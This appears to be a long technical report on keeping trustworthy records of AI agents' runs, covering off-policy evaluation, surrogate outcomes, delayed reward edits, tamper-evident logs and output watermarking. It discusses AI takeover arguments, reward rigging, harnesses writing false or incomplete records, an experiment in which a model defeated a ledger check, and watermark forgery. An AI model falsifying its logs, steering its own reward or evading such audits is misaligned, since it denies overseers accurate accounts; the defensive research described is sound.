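### Outcomes nobody reports

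*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) studies a system that must keep choosing without knowing whether a missing purchase will never happen or will come later, perhaps too late to be observed. Its analysis assumes that the distribution of delays is already known, but knowing it wouldn't help with an outcome that happened but that nobody recorded.

Suppose the company asks managers to mark each contract that ended well, and after two years 40 per cent have a mark. This could mean that 40 per cent ended well and managers marked them all, or that 80 per cent ended well and managers forgot to mark half of them. The log gives only the product of the success rate and the reporting rate, and waiting longer doesn't separate them. The bias is worse if managers pay more attention to one option than the other. For example, they may report every problem with the new template because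 they dislike it, and overlook problems with the suppliers' terms.

The company could reduce this problem by requiring an explicit entry such as "closed, no loss", so that nobody reads an empty field as a good result. It could also pick some contracts with no recorded outcome at random and phone their managers to estimate the reporting rate for each option.

### Estimating what another choice would have earned

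Once the outcomes are in, the trainer wants to know how well a new system would have done on the same cases. Doing this with a log made by a different system is called off-policy evaluation. Write μ(a|x) for the probability that the old system picks action a in context x, and π(a|x) for the probability that the new one would. The reward r(x, a) is a number that scores the outcome. In context x, the new system's expected reward is

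Σₐ π(a|x) × r(x, a)

where Σₐ means a sum over all actions. The log contains rewards only for actions that the old system picked, so it has too many of the old system's favourites. Inverse propensity scoring corrects this by multiplying each logged reward by the weight π(a|x)/μ(a|x). Averaged over the old system's choices, the weighted reward is

Σₐ μ(a|x) × [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] × r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) × r(x, a)

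because μ cancels. The average of the weighted rewards in the log is therefore an unbiased estimate of what the new system would earn.

Take ten logged choices, made with probability 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The agent chose B twice. One of those contracts ended without an avoidable loss (reward 1) and the other didn't (reward 0). A new system that always chooses B has π = 1 for B and π = 0 for A, so the eight A contracts get a weight of zero and the two B contracts get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is

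(1/10) × (5 × 1 + 5 × 0) = 0.5.

The plain average of the two B rewards is also 0.5, but the weights matter when the agent chooses B more often in easy cases. Suppose the company has ten contracts with reliable suppliers, which all go well whatever the terms, and ten with unreliable suppliers, which all go badly. The agent picks B with probability 0.8 for reliable suppliers and 0.2 for unreliable ones, which gives eight B contracts with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The plain average of these rewards is 0.8, although always choosing B would earn an average of 0.5 per contract. The weighted estimate is (1/20) × 8 × (1/0.8) = 0.5, which is correct.

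An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a small sample. If the agent in the first example had happened to choose B three times, with a reward of 1 each time, the estimate would have been 1.5, even though the maximum reward is 1. The problem is worse for rarer options. When every reward is 1, the variance of a single weighted reward is 1/μ − 1, which is 4 for a propensity of 0.2 and 99 for a propensity of 0.01.

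### A missing propensity and an option never tried

If the ten records did not include propensities, a trainer would have to assume them. A trainer who assumed that the agent chose between A and B with equal probability would give the successful B contract a weight of 2 and estimate 0.2. A trainer who assumed a probability of 0.1 for B would estimate 1. The rewards and the arithmetic are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed propensity.

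The trainer could try to reconstruct the propensity from the agent's past choices, since it chose B in two cases out of ten. This works if the record includes everything that influenced the choice and there are enough similar cases to count. If the agent also looked at a delivery date that isn't in the log, the reconstructed propensity will be wrong, and the trainer can't detect the error from the log.

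With a language model, it isn't obvious which probability to store. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and is usually tiny. The propensity for choosing a 10 per cent limit is the sum of the probabilities of every text that sets that limit, and there are thousands of ways to word it. It is easier to have ordinary software choose between A and B with known probabilities, and leave the model to write the draft. If the model has to choose, the record should store the probabilities after the temperature and any other sampling settings have been applied, because the choice was sampled from those.

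Even a very long log can't show how well an option works if the agent never tried it. Suppose option C, a compromise with a 5 per cent limit, always had a propensity of zero. None of the ten records gets any weight, so the formula gives an estimate of zero for always choosing C. The log would be the same whether C prevented every loss or none, so no other formula can recover the answer without assuming that C resembles A or B. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) states the corresponding condition for an experiment with one treatment: for every kind of participant, the probability of getting the treatment must be above zero and below one.

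An agent at temperature zero never meets this condition, because it always picks the option it ranks highest. The company would have to add some randomness, for instance by using C in 5 per cent of drafts. It would then accept some contracts that it expects to be slightly worse, so it would presumably limit the experiment to terms its lawyers find acceptable.

### Why long trajectories are harder

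A real agent makes many choices in a run, and the weight for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = [π(a₁)/μ(a₁)] × [π(a₂)/μ(a₂)] × … × [π(a_H)/μ(a_H)]

where H is the number of steps and each probability depends on everything that came before. If the new system is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight reaches 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, after 100 steps. With a ratio of 0.9 per step it falls to about 1/38,000. A few trajectories can therefore decide the whole estimate, while the rest hardly count.

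The problem gets worse the more the two systems differ. Suppose the old system tosses a fair coin at each step and the new one picks the first option 55 per cent of the time. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9, and the average squared weight over 100 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so a moderately large log would be enough. If the new system picks the first option 80 per cent of the time, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and the average squared weight is 1.36¹⁰⁰, or about 23 trillion. The estimate is still unbiased, but using it would take more contracts than any company will ever have.

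Trainers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. Changing fewer of the system's choices would often be better. If the new system differs from the old one only in how it chooses the template, the ratio is 1 at the other 99 steps, and the weight depends on one propensity. A company that knows which few choices it may want to revise could record those propensities carefully and not worry much about the rest.

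### Credit when only the end result is known

Even a precise estimate for a whole system doesn't show which steps contributed to the result. If the agent both used the company's template and asked for a second delivery date in half of its runs, and did neither in the other half, no number of contracts could separate the two effects, because the choices never varied independently.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that sees only the total reward at the end of each run and needs roughly C × H³/ε² attempts to learn. H is again the number of steps, ε is how far the result may fall short of the best possible one, and C measures how hard the possible situations are to explore. If C and ε stay the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the attempts by eight, a large but manageable increase.

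They also built a two-step task that is much harder to learn without intermediate rewards. The reward depends on d numerical features. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² attempts are enough. With only the total reward, every method needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d. These results assume a learner that can keep trying new actions, so a company with a fixed log is in a worse position. The findings are a good reason to store intermediate results where they exist, such as the lawyer's corrections to a draft or the foundry's objection to a clause.

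### Predicting the long-run result from early measurements

Intermediate results can also shorten the wait. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. Athey and colleagues combine several surrogates into a surrogate index, which is the long-run outcome Y that one would expect given the surrogates S and the background facts X:

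surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The method uses two datasets. The researcher estimates the index from an older dataset that has both the surrogates and the long-run outcomes. The newer dataset comes from an experiment and has the treatment and the surrogates, but no long-run outcomes yet. The researcher calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the average in the treated group with the average in the untreated group.

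Suppose the pump company's old contracts show that each day of delay on the first delivery predicts €3,000 of eventual losses, and each early complaint predicts €10,000. The agent now adds a clause requiring monthly progress reports to a random half of its drafts. On average, contracts with the clause have first deliveries two days sooner and 0.5 fewer early complaints than those without it. The predicted saving is 2 × €3,000 + 0.5 × €10,000 = €11,000 per contract, and the company has this estimate after a few months instead of years.

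The estimate requires an unbiased comparison in the experiment, which randomisation provides. It also requires surrogacy, meaning that once the surrogates and background facts are known, the treatment provides no further information about the long-run outcome. Clause 14 shows how surrogacy can fail. A limit on liability needn't change how late the castings are or the number of complaints, but it changes how much money the company gets back. The index would then be the same for a 1 per cent limit and a 10 per cent limit, so the estimated effect would be zero.

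The remaining assumption, comparability, is that the surrogates predict the outcome in the new data as they did in the old. Athey and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate the danger of relying on one surrogate. If clicks predicted purchases when advertisements were informative, a researcher who uses clicks alone will overrate an advertisement that attracts clicks but no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate probably reduces the error. An agent trained to improve an early measurement seems especially likely to violate comparability, because it may find ways to raise the measurement that were absent from the old data.

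Researchers cannot test surrogacy or comparability when one dataset lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. To check the method, Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment in four parts of California with nine years of results. They hid the long-run results for Riverside and hid who had received training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Surrogates from the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the true long-run effect on employment in Riverside, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller. This result is encouraging but covers only one programme, and Athey and colleagues want a library of indices that researchers have checked case by case. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach for Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) shows how to give a range for the effect instead of a single number when surrogacy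 is in doubt.

A company can run the equivalent check by keeping records open after it makes the early estimate, then comparing the estimate with what eventually happened. The definitions of the measurements must also stay the same, because the index is useless if "late" meant one day in the old contracts and one week in the new ones.

### Revising the reward after the fact

A trainer can also use an early estimate and correct it later. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) describes an imaginary company that trains a powerful model called Alex with human feedback. In the discussion below the post, Cotra explains that the company could reward an action immediately with its best guess. If it later learned that the reward should have been different, it would go back, edit the reward and rerun the training update,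 even if the task had lasted only an hour.

For the January contract, the company might give a reward of 0.8 when the lawyer approves the draft, then change it to −0.5 in September. In the simplest kind of training, each update makes the recorded action more likely in proportion to its reward, so the correction is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3. The trainer therefore needs both rewards and the full context and output. By September the model has changed and may be much more or less likely to write the January text, so the trainer also needs the January propensity to adjust for the difference. Even then, the correction doesn't remove the first update's effects on everything the model has learned since. To remove those, the company would have to restore the January model and train it again.

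Cotra expects companies to edit rewards by default, because it would improve a model's long-range planning without slowing training. The model always has a good enough reward to train on, and that reward gets better as information comes in. Editing can also discourage bad behaviour that people notice only later.

The objection to editing rewards later is that it may teach the model to care about the distant future. The commenter PeterMcCluskey had expected Alex to be more short-sighted than the people running the company, since near-term results are easier to train on. After Cotra's explanation, he wondered whether Alex would come to care about outcomes months away, which he thought was fairly close to what a major danger would require. Another comment, which others in the thread credit to Carl Shulman, argues that editing "breaks myopia as a safety property", where myopia means caring only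 about the task at hand. A model whose reward for a short task can change at any time has a reason to think about who will control its rewards later. Cotra agrees that such a model may accept a low reward now if it expects a later edit to raise it.

Another commenter, "Not Relevant", conceded that editing would teach models to value things over a longer term, but wasn't convinced that those things would be harmful, because a model might come to want people to be happy in the long run. TurnTrout questioned whether training with rewards makes a model want reward at all. He pointed out that neuroscientists know stimulating the brain can produce intense reward, yet they don't wire up their own brains. Cotra answered that her claim was about behaviour, and that training favours models that work out how to get the most reward, whatever they value.

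It seems to me that both sides could be right about different models. — 

An agent might learn from the September correction only to use the current template, a habit that doesn't require thinking about the future. A model that understands how its training works, and knows that people edit rewards months later, has more reason to plan around the edits. The thread contains arguments but no experiments, so it can't show which kind of model the editing would produce.

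The source of the late information matters too. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* analyses agents that act while the process that sets their reward is still running. Its running example is a child asking its parents for career advice. If the child knows what each parent will say, it can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The paper's term for a process that can be steered this way is "riggable". An agent that drafts contracts and also writes the loss reports could steer the reported losses in a similar way. The September figure should therefore come from the accounts department, through a system the agent can't write to.

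A trainer can also keep late outcomes out of the reward altogether. In a method David Lindner described on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, a person rewards each step according to how good the plan looks in advance. The pump company's records would still be useful, because the person judging a new draft could look up what earlier contracts with a 1 per cent limit had cost.

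## System designs: making records hard to alter or leave incomplete

Replays and outcome joins help only if the January record is still intact in September. Suppose the pump company bought its agent as a finished product, so the vendor keeps the log. Entry 41 shows that the agent fetched the 2022 template after the company had marked it as withdrawn. The vendor may have to pay the €180,000, and it is also best placed to change entry 41. If the company ran the agent itself and the log showed that its lawyer had ignored a warning, the company would have a similar reason to alter the log.

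An agent can also alter its own record if the harness, the program that calls tools on the model's behalf, saves that record where the agent can edit files. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness writes the record in all of them. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### From a single hash to a published root

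The fingerprints described earlier are called hashes. SHA-256, a common function for computing them, produces 32 bytes however long the data is. The recorder first has to put the data into a fixed format, because two programs may write the same fields in different orders and get different hashes.

A hash stored beside its entry gives little protection, since anyone who edits the entry can recompute the hash. A hash chain puts the hash of each entry inside the next one. If the vendor changes entry 41, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 42. To hide the change, the vendor has to rewrite entry 42, which changes its hash too, and so on to the end of the log. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed linking hashes this way to stop people from backdating documents.

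Rewriting the whole log is easy, since a computer can rehash 10,000 entries in about a second. Signing the entries with a secret key stops anyone who lacks the key, but it doesn't stop the vendor, who has it. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) studied what happens when an attacker takes over the logging machine. A well-designed log can still reveal changes to entries written before the break-in, but nobody can guarantee that entries written after it are accurate.

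The remedy is to give someone else a copy of the latest hash, which takes up only 32 bytes. That hash depends on every earlier entry, so whoever holds the copy can later expose a change anywhere in the log up to that point.

With a plain chain, though, checking entry 41 against the witness's copy means going through every later entry as well, including other customers' business. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash remains, called the root. Take a log of eight entries, and write H for the hash function. To check entry 3, the reader computes:

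- h₃ = H(entry 3)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The reader needs only entry 3 and three hashes from the log's keeper (h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈), which are called an inclusion proof. If hashing these together in the right order gives the witness's root, entry 3 was in the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries has about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

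Crosby and Wallach designed efficient versions of such trees for logs in 2009. Certificate Transparency, a 2013 standard, applies them to the certificates that identify websites, and its public logs now cover billions of certificates. The standard also uses consistency proofs, short lists of hashes showing that a newer log begins with all of the older one, unchanged.

The witness has to be independent, because an append-only log run by the operator still leaves everyone trusting the operator (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026). *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several kinds of witness. A time-stamping service or a transparency log works well if the parties agreed in advance to trust it, which the pump company and its vendor could do in their contract. The paper recommends a public blockchain for parties that made no such agreement. None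 of this is routine yet, and according to the draft specification *The Agent Record* (2026), no deployed standard lets an outsider check an agent's claimed history without trusting its operator or platform.

### Recorders built for agents

The Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype that intercepts an agent's tool calls. For each call, it stores the proposed action, policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, and where the context, code and delegated authority came from. It leaves out the reasoning trace, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree from them, combines the tree's root with the previous batch's, and publishes the result on a blockchain.

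Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions and measured how often a verifier noticed.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different logs to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

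With the hash chain, the verifier missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The bottom row covers a vendor that keeps one log for the customer and another for the auditor. Each log is valid by itself, so only a comparison with a published root reveals the deception.

The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because the software had to close and sign a batch, which a production system could do in the background. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Larger batches cost less but leave more of the recent entries unprotected. At one event per second, a batch of 1,000 can leave about 17 minutes of entries unprotected.

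*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) puts the recorder in a separate process, PunkGo, on the user's own computer. The agent must submit each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and enough of its resource budget left, adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. An action can also wait for human approval, and PunkGo logs both the request and the answer. The median delay was 0.7 milliseconds for reading and 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, at about 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the software loads every hash first. Zhang tried to test a log of 100,000 entries and found it impractical.

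Zhang ran five tests. In one, he edited the third entry directly in the database, and the inclusion proof failed, as it should. In another, an agent submitted 15 permitted actions and five forbidden ones. PunkGo recorded the 15 and refused the rest without logging them, so an investigator couldn't see from this log that the agent had attempted the forbidden actions. The other three tests covered proofs checked by independent software, actions outside an agent's permissions, and overspending.

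Zhang excludes attacks by anyone with administrator rights, who could stop PunkGo, change the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer the user usually has those rights. PunkGo can therefore protect a user's record from the agent, but the record won't convince the user's opponent in a dispute until an outside witness holds the roots. PunkGo can export roots for this purpose but doesn't yet publish them.

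Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, runs inside the agent. A developer adds it with one line of Python, and it writes a chained entry for each tool call, model call, data access and approval (Zorz, 2026). It stores hashes of the arguments and a redacted summary instead of the originals. This makes the log safer to show a customer, but a company that wants to replay a run has to keep the full inputs elsewhere.

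*halo-record* needs an outside witness to be what its project page advertises, "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". Without one, Zorz explains, a vendor could delete the records of an embarrassing day, rebuild the hash chain and present a consistent file. Kuan's remedy is a witness that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. He plans to fund the project by selling this service.

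### Entries that were false or never written

A valid chain with an independent witness shows that nobody has changed the entries since the witness stored the hash, but the entries may have been false when the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and making the tool write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, yet the chain verified in all 28.

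A record can be incomplete without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as released. When the model requests several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records from one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, although each record looked complete.

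PunkGo has the same weakness, because its stated guarantee of completeness covers only actions that the agent submits. The agent runs shell commands itself, then reports each command's exit code and hashes of its input and output. PunkGo checks the report's format but not whether the report is true. Zhang leaves it to other software to confine the agent. Without that software, the agent could run a command and never report it.

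Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography can't reveal actions left out of a log. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the agent's log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, and so would its hashes, its signatures and the root held by the witness. Any check that uses only this log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't reliably confirm the claim.

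Disproving the claim takes less evidence than proving it. One email is enough if the agent certainly sent it and a complete list of approvals doesn't include it. In Zhao's worked example, the sender of one email is uncertain, because the firm's mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows only three. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao leaves it undecided until another record identifies the sender.

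Careful reading may not reveal that something is missing from a record. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records and gave the altered copies and the originals separately to three AI models. Two of the models flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies. The third flagged 85 per cent, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37 per cent.

### A second account of the same run

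Omissions in the harness's record show up when a separate system also records the run. That system is best placed where the harness must pass something to the outside world. Dai and colleagues put a logging proxy between the harness and the model, and separately recorded every process the harness started and every file it changed. They compared this ledger with the harness's record. An item found only in the ledger is an omission, and an item found only in the harness's record is a fabrication or a rewrite.

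To make the test fair, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparison before running the agents with a new model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The ledger needed to hold only slightly more data than the records themselves, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much space. They also closed the harness's other routes to the network, leaving only the proxy.

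They also tried to defeat their own method. A model that knew the rules got past the original check in all 35 attempts by copying a genuine sentence to a new place in the record. A one-line change that lets each sentence in the ledger match only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. In another attack, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the ledger also recorded the false result. The test program's exit code exposed the change in all 11 cases. A template has no exit code, so a harness that gave the model a false version of clause 14 would probably go undetected.

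Anyone relying on the ledger must also trust whoever runs it. A vendor that runs both the harness and the ledger can rewrite both. Dai and colleagues therefore compared the ledger with the model provider's own stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched exactly. The pump company could run the same check if the provider still had its copies in September.

Other designs try to make a missing entry obvious. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders at model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations, and numbers the entries on each channel, so a jump from entry 15 to entry 17 shows that one is missing. This doesn't help with a channel that has no recorder. The stricter design in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires the software to store an entry before the action takes effect, so an agent presumably has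 to stop whenever the recorder fails.

The service that an agent calls can also keep a record. In the Sello protocol, which Figuera (2026) describes in *Notarized Agents*, the service signs a receipt for each request with its own key and sends it to a public log. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. In the contract case, the rating service's receipt would contain hashes of the January request and of the rating it returned. The vendor couldn't forge the receipt, and the company could compare it with its own copy of the answer. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes.

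Receipts would help less with the 2022 template, because it came from the company's own library, so the company would in effect be signing its own receipt. Figuera lists further limits. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service can collude with the agent's operator. The public log can also withhold receipts. If it returns only ten of the twenty it holds, each of the ten will still pass every check. The greatest obstacle is that services have little reason to sign receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

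Of these methods, a gateway run by a different team or firm looks the most practical for the pump company, since it needs no cooperation from suppliers. But it would record only the traffic that passes through it.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

A log that nobody can change conflicts with any duty to delete. If the manager's January request included a foundry employee's home address, privacy law may entitle the employee to have it erased, but removing the entry would break the chain.

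The usual remedy is to keep the content out of the chain. The recorder encrypts the content, stores it separately, and puts only a hash and a few details, such as the time and the tool's name, in the chained entry. To delete the content, the company destroys the encryption key, which also makes any backup copies unreadable. The chain can still be verified. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the software also clears the encrypted content once its retention period ends and adds an entry recording that it did so. Zhang proposes destroying keys in PunkGo but has not implemented this.

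The Agent Flight Recorder computes a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. This lets a company give an auditor the keys to some events without exposing the others. But deleting an event's key has no effect while the batch key exists, because the software can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, anyone who still has the master secret can recompute the batch key. It seems safer to give each sensitive entry its own random key, though the company would then have to store many more keys.

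The remaining hash can also reveal the content if the original text was short and predictable. If the text was a percentage from 1 to 100, for example, anyone can hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing, and destroying that number along with the key, prevents this. So does hashing the encrypted text instead of the original, as Zhang suggests.

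Destroying an encryption key also makes the evidence it protects unreadable. If the pump company destroys keys after six months, an investigator in September could still prove that the agent fetched a template on 14 January, but could no longer read the limit in that template.

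## Experiments: matching a finished output to the record of its making

An intact log is useful only if someone can find the right entry. In September the pump company has a signed contract with no run number on it. If the text is identical to a stored draft, a fingerprint is enough to find the run. Matching is harder if the manager has edited the text, if the output is a picture that somebody uploaded and downloaded again, or if it is code that other programmers have since changed. Researchers and companies have tried four methods: searching a store of past outputs, hiding an identifier in the wording, attaching signed metadata to the file, and labelling code when it enters a project.

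### Searching a store of past outputs

A provider can keep every output and compare a new text with all of them. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tried two ways of comparing. In one, a neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score for two texts with vectors y and y′ is the cosine of the angle between them:

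score = (y · y′) / (|y| × |y′|)

Identical texts score 1. The other method, BM25, is an older search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. With either method, the provider reports a match if any stored text scores above a threshold.

Krishna and colleagues used two stores of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of books and one in the style of Wikipedia. They had a second model paraphrase a sample of 2,000 outputs, then searched for the originals with a threshold that let 1 per cent of human-written texts through as false matches. BM25, which did better than vector search, found 97.3 per cent of the paraphrases in the book store and 80.4 per cent in the Wikipedia store. With only a million outputs in each store, the figures were 98.3 and 90.0 per cent. With only 20 tokens to search for, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases, and its success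 rate levelled off at about 50 tokens. The language models in these tests are long obsolete, but that matters less here than for most detectors, because the search doesn't depend on how human the writing looks.

Repeated paraphrasing makes the search less reliable. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues passed texts of about 300 tokens through a paraphrasing model up to five times, and the search's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to below 60. Human raters judged that about 70 per cent of the paraphrases preserved the content well. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a search can therefore fail either because it missed a text with the same meaning or because the meaning changed. A manager who edits a contract isn't trying to hide its origin, so one round of paraphrasing is probably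 the closer comparison.

These rates also measure an easier task than the pump company's. Krishna and colleagues counted a text as found if any stored output scored above the threshold, so the rates show how well the search recognises a model's writing, but not how often the best match came from the right run.

### False matches in a store of a billion outputs

A popular provider's store would be far larger than 15 million outputs. If every unrelated output has the same independent chance of a false match, a 1 per cent rate of false matches in a store of 15 million implies a chance of about 1 in 1.5 billion for each stored output. With a billion outputs and the same threshold, an unrelated text would get 0.67 false matches on average and have about a 49 per cent chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.67)).

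Now suppose an auditor submits 1,000 contracts. The provider's model wrote 100 of them, and the search finds 80 of those.

| Size of store | Correct matches | False matches among the other 900 | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 billion | 80 | about 440 | 15% |

For contracts, the real figure could be worse, because thousands of companies use nearly the same wording for late delivery. The provider could raise the threshold, but would then miss more of the edited texts. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only the period in which somebody probably generated the text. The pump company could narrow the search further by asking the provider to search only the company's own account in January. That would remove almost all the unrelated outputs, but the manager's three similar drafts from the same morning would remain, and all three would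 probably score above the threshold.

The provider would also have to return the run number. Krishna and colleagues recommend that a public search service answer only yes or no, to protect other users' privacy, and a yes would not help the company find the January run.

OpenAI used this kind of search for Sora, the video generator it closed in April 2026. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says the company's internal image and audio search tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but gives no rate. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that a provider could also link stored outputs to user accounts, but that this fails if somebody runs an open model on their own computer.

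### Hiding an identifier in the choice of words

A watermark puts the evidence in the text itself, so the reader doesn't need a store to detect it. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into two halves. It then makes the tokens in one half slightly more probable. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the splits and count. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 come from the favoured halves. If 130 do, the excess is

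(130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.2 standard deviations,

which would happen by luck in fewer than one text in 50,000.

Detecting the watermark only shows that a watermarked model wrote the text. To store an identifier, the software uses the key to select one of the identifier's bits at each token, and that bit determines which half of the vocabulary to favour. The reader recovers each bit by counting how many of its tokens indicate a 0 and how many a 1. A 16-bit identifier has 65,536 possible values, which might be enough to number a provider's business customers. A 32-bit identifier has 4.3 billion, which a provider numbering a billion outputs a day would use up in less than five days. Identifying single runs at that rate would require about 48 bits.

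More bits leave fewer votes for each one, and a single wrong bit makes the whole identifier wrong. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has each token carry votes for several bits instead of one, and adds an error-correcting code whose spare bits let the reader repair mistakes. The repair takes account of how close each vote was, so a bit decided by 100 votes to 99 counts for less than one decided by 100 to 0. A random mask also reverses the favoured half about half the time, so the model's word probabilities don't change on average.

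The experiments measured how often the reader recovered the whole identifier from unedited text. The best rival in the table is the most successful of five other methods, most from 2025 and 2026.

| Identifier | WeaveMark, 200 tokens | Best rival, 200 tokens | WeaveMark, 500 tokens | Best rival, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 99.0% | 77.5% | not reported | not reported |
| 32 bits | 89.4% | 17.1% | not reported | not reported |
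| 48 bits | 57.8% | 0.3% | 96.9% | 42.8% |
| 64 bits | 25.6% | 0% | 89.3% | 16.7% |

A whole contract would therefore have room for a run number, but clause 14 on its own might not. From 50 tokens, the method recovered a 16-bit identifier 76 per cent of the time, enough to suggest which customer generated the text but not which run. The method may also work less well on contracts than on the news and general text in these tests, because standard legal wording leaves the model fewer word choices for encoding the identifier.

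Editing reduces the recovery rate, and some kinds of editing do far more harm than others. These results are for 16 bits in 200 tokens:

| Change to the text | WeaveMark | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off 20% of the text | 98.4% | 65.6% |
| Replace 10% of tokens with synonyms | 81.8% | 25.0% |
| Summarise to half the length | 80.3% | 21.0% |
| Delete 20% of tokens, scattered through the text | 73.0% | 15.5% |
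| Translate into French and back | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Scattered changes are worse than cuts because each split depends on the two tokens before it, so replacing one token can spoil the votes at three positions. Longer identifiers are more fragile. Replacing 10 per cent of the words reduced recovery of a 32-bit identifier to 32 per cent, and replacing 20 per cent reduced it to 3 per cent.

A failed reading may also point to the wrong customer. The reader's software always picks the closest valid identifier, so after text is translated into French and back, it would usually return a wrong identifier instead of nothing. If all 65,536 identifiers belong to customers, every wrong reading points to a real customer. A provider could reduce this risk by giving a million customers randomly assigned 32-bit identifiers, since only about one in 4,300 random wrong identifiers would then belong to a customer.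 But longer identifiers are harder to read.

Published accuracy figures need careful reading because they can count either single bits or whole identifiers. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90 per cent extraction accuracy after paraphrasing, with 32 bits in 300 tokens. Whether that is good depends on which it counts. In Park and colleagues' tests, an earlier method called BiMark got 93 per cent of individual bits right but recovered the whole 32-bit identifier only 21 per cent of the time.

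Someone could also forge a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model many times, worked out the watermark's pattern, and showed that a person could use it to write text that the detector attributed to the model. A forged identifier would be more harmful because it could implicate a particular customer.

### The watermarks now in use

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks in 2026 because of EU rules, but the marks don't seem designed for tracing a text to the run that produced it. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic marks the output of Claude models released from 2 August onwards, and that the mark contains no customer identity, prompt or conversation data. InfoQ adds that such marks are much harder to detect in text that has been translated or paraphrased, or that is under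 about 60 tokens, and that repetitive code can cause false alarms.

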